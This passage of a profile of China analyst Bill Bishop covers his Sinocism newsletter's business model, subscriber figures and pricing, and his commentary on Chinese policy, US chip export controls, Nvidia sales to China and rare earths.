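The subscriber list was worth more to him. When he brought his readers to Axios, he secured the right to take the combined list with him if he left. Axios China had passed 50,000 subscribers by June 2018, and Bishop left with about 60,000 names, twice as many as he had started with. Axios continued the newsletter, later under the journalist Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian, and kept sending it to the same readers. The additional 30,000 or so had signed up for a free, general newsletter, so they were probably less likely to pay than the readers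 who had followed Bishop from Beijing. But he could write to them directly, and if 5% eventually subscribed, he would gain about 1,500 paying readers.

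## An independent analyst of China and its technology rivalry with the United States, 2019–2026

Since leaving Axios in May 2019, Bishop has worked for himself in Washington. He described his job to Turvill as "analyst, commentator and meta-editor", and doesn't call himself a journalist. Most of the reporting in Sinocism comes from other publications, and he selects and interprets it.

### Four issues a week

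Sinocism's daily edition comes out four times a week. Bishop promises subscribers commentary, links and occasional original reporting. He is less strict about language than he was in Beijing. He now translates important official documents for newcomers and often prints the Chinese beneath the English so that specialists can check the wording.

Some readers have asked Bishop for more essays, and on some days he wants to "blow the whole thing up and start over". He mostly leaves the format alone because thousands of people are used to it. Based on his earlier work on websites, he expects many customers to dislike any big change, even one that improves the product.

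He also runs online discussions, which he limits to paying subscribers to keep out spam and most of the nastiness. He has removed a couple of people who ignored his requests to behave. One told him that paying gave them the right to carry on, and Bishop replied, "No, it's my community." He refunded the people he removed.

Since 2022, Bishop has recorded a podcast, Sharp China, with Andrew Sharp, who has a background in sports journalism. Play Podcasts lists it as a weekly show. Sharp works for Ben Thompson, who had pressed Bishop to start charging for Sinocism. The podcast comes with a subscription to either Sinocism or Stratechery Plus, Thompson's bundle of newsletters and podcasts, which cost $15 a month in 2025. Thompson's technology readers can therefore hear Bishop without buying his newsletter.

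Bishop has also been a nonresident fellow at the Lowy Institute, but that appointment may have ended. The institute's website gave him the title in 2024, but by June 2026 his biography there omitted it and was otherwise unchanged.

### From an official text to a judgement

Every December, China's leaders hold the Central Economic Work Conference to set policy for the coming year. State media then publish a readout, an official summary full of set phrases. Bishop (2025), in *Central Economic Work Conference concludes; Five Musts and Eight Key Tasks*, translated the whole readout and quoted it at length in Chinese and English. Non-subscribers can read much of that issue, dated 12 December.

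He told readers there were no surprises. The readout mostly filled in details from a meeting earlier that week of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so leaders. He found no sign of more aggressive stimulus or a change in currency policy. The wording supports his reading, since the leaders promised a "moderately loose" monetary policy but also told party and government offices to get used to tightening their belts.

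His second conclusion came from one sentence. The seventh of eight "key tasks" for 2026 covered jobs, school places and medical insurance, and included a call to promote a positive view of marriage and childbearing and to "strive to stabilize" the number of births. Bishop took this to mean that the leadership would "push harder on baby-making", and he linked to the previous year's readout for comparison. This is a reasonable reading of the leaders' priorities, but the sentence contains no budget or deadline, so it is weak evidence of what officials will do.

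Bishop thought the politics might be at least as interesting as the economics. The state broadcaster CCTV customarily shows the Politburo members who attend the conference, but Ma Xingrui, a member, did not appear. Ma had also been missing from CCTV's report on a Politburo study session in November. Bishop wrote that rumours of an investigation into Ma now looked "more likely to be correct". This was careful wording, since two absences are better evidence than one but a long illness could explain both. He was less careful when he wrote "So the purges continue…" after mentioning two military officials whose absence someone on X had noticed.

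Bishop also analyses official statistics. In September 2026, Sinocism covered figures showing that consumer prices had risen in August. Petrol accounted for just over half of the monthly increase, and oil and metals for about 78% of the rise in producer prices. He concluded that "the mess in the Middle East" had helped end China's deflation, but that the figures did not prove a lasting recovery in companies' ability to raise prices at home.

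### A longer list and a lower conversion rate

In July 2021, Bishop told Turvill that Sinocism had more than 90,000 subscribers, of whom a "single-digit percentage" paid. He had 142,000 people on his free list when he spoke to Morrissey. That interview is undated but probably took place in early 2023, because Morrissey wanted to ask about China's chaotic exit from its Covid restrictions. Bishop's newsletters now have nearly 400,000 readers in total. He doesn't publish the number who pay, but the Lowy Institute puts it at "thousands".

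Much of the growth before the Morrissey interview came from a Substack feature that lets writers recommend one another. Someone who signs up for one newsletter sees a list of others with the boxes already ticked and can join them all with one click. Bishop's free list "really shot up" when Substack introduced this, but many of the new subscribers had never read him. The share of his list that paid fell, and so did the response to his emailed special offers.

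A newsletter's conversion rate can fall without the business shrinking. In an invented example, 7% of a list of 90,000 people pay, so the writer has 6,300 customers. If another 50,000 people join and only 1% of them pay, the writer has 6,800 customers, but the conversion rate drops to just under 5%.

Bishop told Morrissey that his own rate was towards the lower end of 5% to 10%. The average subscriber paid about $110 a year, because some had group discounts or older prices. At a rate of 5%, he would have had about 7,100 paying subscribers and revenue of roughly $780,000 a year before fees. This is only an estimate, but it fits the annual revenue he gave Turvill in 2021, "more than zero, less than a million".

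A full-price Sinocism subscription still cost $168 a year in early 2023. It now costs $218 a year or $20 a month. The annual price is above the $200 at which Bishop's MarketWatch research had found that demand dropped. But that research was about twenty years old, and American consumer prices have risen by about a third since late 2017 alone. After inflation, a subscription costs roughly what it did when he set the $168 price.

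Bishop considered writing a simpler free weekly, supported by advertising, for people who would never subscribe, much as he had done at Axios. He would keep all the revenue, since Substack takes no share of advertisements that writers sell themselves. When he spoke to Morrissey, he hadn't started because it meant writing another newsletter and finding sponsors. He wanted a sponsor to commit to three months first.

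He has also decided against building a larger company. Research firms can charge financial clients tens of thousands of dollars a year for information about China, but he thinks the market for a newsletter at his price is too small to support a big staff. One competitor had to publish its accounts because it raised money by crowdfunding. Its newsletter business was smaller than his and the company made no money, yet it sought a valuation of $40 million. Bishop joked that he hoped it would succeed, because he could then sell Sinocism at a discount.

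The disadvantage is that nobody can easily replace him. He told Morrissey that he had been ill with Covid for 12 days and couldn't take two weeks off. On 13 January 2026, a relative's medical procedure left him time for only a short issue.

### Huawei and the limits on chips

Bishop was writing about China's wish to do without American technology well before Washington began restricting it. About a year after leaving Beijing, he told CKGSB that China wanted its own semiconductor industry so it would no longer need foreign chips. He said Americans could learn this by "just listening to what the Communist Party says".

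In May 2019, the US government restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. A few days later, the Commerce Department issued a licence that let Huawei buy some American goods until 19 August. Many people thought Washington was backing down, but Bishop (2019), in *No reprieve for Huawei; Protracted war; PRC buying Ukrainian military tech*, argued that the reprieve was for network operators in the United States and elsewhere that relied on Huawei equipment and needed time to adjust. Huawei itself was still under the restrictions. In the same issue, he described Xi's speeches on a tour of Jiangxi province as a reminder of the party's past sacrifices and a warning of more to come.

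In October 2022, the United States greatly broadened its export controls, or limits on selling certain technologies abroad, by restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In February 2026, Bishop told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that the rules were "not a clean set of controls by any means." He said Chinese companies could rent as many of the best chips from Nvidia, the leading maker, as they wanted, as long as the chips sat in data centres outside China.

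His other example was less certain. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was reportedly training a new model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it wasn't supposed to have. Bishop told TBPN that "somehow they have the Blackwells". His December newsletter had also included Nvidia's response that it had seen no evidence of the smuggling scheme the report described. The overseas data centres support his argument better because that example doesn't depend on proving smuggling.

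He had doubts about restricting Chinese products as well. When TBPN's hosts asked about the American ban on new drones from DJI, a Chinese company, he said it was too early for American drone makers to celebrate. DJI's drones were the best and cheapest, police departments needed them, and some supposedly non-Chinese drones would probably still contain Chinese parts. He hoped the rules would help American companies catch up, but said "we have to be competitive".

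### AI Plus, the H20 and the H200

In 2025, the argument over chips turned to what Nvidia could legally sell to China. In August, Washington began granting licences to sell the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in exchange for 15% of the company's revenue from chips in China. But Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia and reportedly warned Chinese firms not to buy, according to Sinocism's *Two Weeks of Nvidia Angst; Stocks and Real Estate*, the notes for an episode of Sharp China. Bishop connected Nvidia's difficulties with a Politburo meeting on AI that spring. The episode list in Podimo's *Sharp China with Bill Bishop* includes his article "April Politburo Study Session on AI is bad news for Nvidia".

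Also in August, China's government published its plan for the "AI Plus" initiative, and Bishop posted a translation. He told TBPN that the aim was to use AI throughout the economy and society, for example in the WeChat app and in medical advice. He thought Beijing was less interested in very large models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. He said China could build all the data centres it wanted "as long as they can get the chips". He also expected officials to press companies to keep workers whom AI might otherwise replace, though he didn't think Beijing had a good solution to youth unemployment.

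This describes the government's priorities better than it describes those of some Chinese companies. DeepSeek was training a new model at the time, and Bishop himself said that China needed foreign chips for training to "keep competitive in the AI game".

Nvidia wanted to sell its B30A chip to China. Bishop (2025) opened his 29 October issue, *Xi-Trump meeting; US to sell Nvidia B30A chips to China*, with an estimate that the chip would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. Trump met Xi in South Korea the next day, but the sale didn't go ahead. Bishop (2025) attributed this to Trump administration officials in the headline of *Xi at APEC; US-China deal; Rare earths; Nvidia thwarted by Trump officials*.

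In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, an older chip that is still far more powerful than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. Bishop and Sharp were unimpressed. The notes in Sinocism's *Trump's Plan to Sell Advanced Chips to China* mention "dubious claims" in Trump's announcement and "searching for arguments in support" of the decision.

The White House said the chips would undergo a security inspection in the United States before going to China. Bishop called this a "charade" and saw no reason for it except to collect the 25%. The US government cannot legally tax exports, but it could charge an import tariff when Nvidia's chips arrived from Taiwan and then let them go on to China. Bishop thought the inspection could hurt Nvidia's sales, because Chinese officials might suspect the Americans of using it to install tracking devices or backdoors.

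He explained to TBPN why Beijing might want the H200 after turning down the H20. Chinese companies could already make decent chips for inference (running a finished AI model) but not the chips they needed for training, and the H200 filled that gap. Beijing could allow some purchases but require buyers to order Chinese chips too, so that local manufacturers kept their customers. His account also gives American officials a reason to hesitate, since the H200 would supply what China lacked. In early February, the State Department still hadn't approved the licences.

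### Rare earths and the summits

Rare earths are metals used in the magnets inside cars, electronics and weapons. China processes most of the world's supply and restricted exports in 2025. In January 2026, Trump threatened a 25% tariff on every country that did business with Iran. In *CCDI; H200s; US-China; Zhong Caiwen; Short newsletter today*, Bishop (2026) thought the threat probably didn't include China because the administration "has been cowed by the rare earths controls". New tariffs would also go against the understanding Trump and Xi had reached in South Korea.

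Fear of losing these metals would explain why Washington avoided another tariff fight, although Trump also had a trip to Beijing to protect. It explains less well why he let Nvidia sell better chips. Bishop's simpler explanation, which he gave to TBPN, was that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could go directly to Trump and persuade him.

Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May. In *Trump arrives in Beijing; Xi's busy Tuesday; Fair competition and unified markets*, Bishop (2026) wrote that little was known about what the visit might achieve. Huang had joined late, boarding in Alaska, and people were speculating about a chip deal. Bishop was also interested that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, was there. Kratsios had recently written a memo accusing foreign companies of distilling American AI models, which means training their own models on the American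 models' output. Bishop and Sharp called that week's podcast "10 Questions and Modest Expectations".

Modest expectations were sensible, at least for AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that both governments saw security threats in advanced AI. Neither had a comprehensive way to manage them at home, let alone together.

In September 2026, Bishop translated the Chinese commerce ministry's reply to an American advisory that accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The ministry said the charge had no factual or legal basis. His podcasts that month included one on "The Limited Potential for a Pacing Deal", apparently an agreement to slow the development of AI. In October, he and Sharp discussed China's own proposed export controls on AI technology. In November, they covered Nvidia in three consecutive episodes,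 one of which was also billed as covering "Profound Anxiety for Chinese AI". Bishop had been reluctant in February to call the rise in Chinese AI shares a bubble, but the title of an episode in late October described it as a bubble that had burst.

The policy he had called "not clean" was still unsettled in December. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said Washington could bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them properly, but that a middle course was more likely.

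Bishop has covered AI safety as a matter of Chinese policy and diplomacy. He is not known to have said publicly whether he thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. The title about a pacing deal suggests doubt that the two governments would agree to one, but it doesn't show whether he thinks they should.

### Criticisms and replies

Bishop told Morrissey that some people call him a Sinophobe and anti-China, while one person renamed his newsletter "Sino-Communism" because they thought he was too much of a "panda hugger". "You can't win," he said, so he writes what he thinks makes sense.

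Bishop's own remarks are better evidence of his leanings than the attacks from both sides, which don't prove that he is balanced, because a writer can be too harsh about one thing and too soft about another. He wants American companies to catch up with Chinese ones. On TBPN, he discussed a report that a purged Chinese general had leaked nuclear secrets to the United States, and said he wished it were true. He plainly hopes that his own country will do well, but this hasn't stopped him from criticising its policies or put off all his Chinese readers. In 2021, a magazine published by Xinhua, the state news agency, called Sinocism a daily must-read for Western elites who follow China, a compliment Bishop displays on his subscription page.

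Bishop's distance from China is a more serious problem. He has lived outside the country since 2015, and about a year after returning to the United States he admitted to CKGSB that it was "difficult to avoid the DC groupthink". He said the newsletter brought him regular conversations with people who knew about China. He can also read most official documents as easily in Washington as in Beijing. But these advantages don't fully replace living in China. He doubted the story about the general partly because he hadn't found anyone in Washington who believed it, which is better evidence of opinion in Washington than of events in Beijing. He did warn TBPN's audience that the Chinese military was "a black box".

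Bishop used to have contributors in China, but he told Morrissey that he stopped using them because it had become so fraught for people there to work for an American media business. The decision spared them that danger but left him with fewer people who could tell him what was happening there.

The paywall limits what non-subscribers can learn from Bishop and how well they can check his record. Bishop (2026), in *The disaster in Nepal and Tibet; Xi at the SCO; Supporting consumption*, gave them eight headings, including "Signals for PRC-US AI dialogue", but none of the text beneath them. His January remark about rare earths appeared in the free opening of an issue, which cut off mid-quotation. Bishop says subscriptions are the newsletter's only source of revenue. He makes some issues and podcast episodes free to everyone and doesn't mind if subscribers occasionally forward an email. Students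 get 70% off, which lowers the annual price to about $65.
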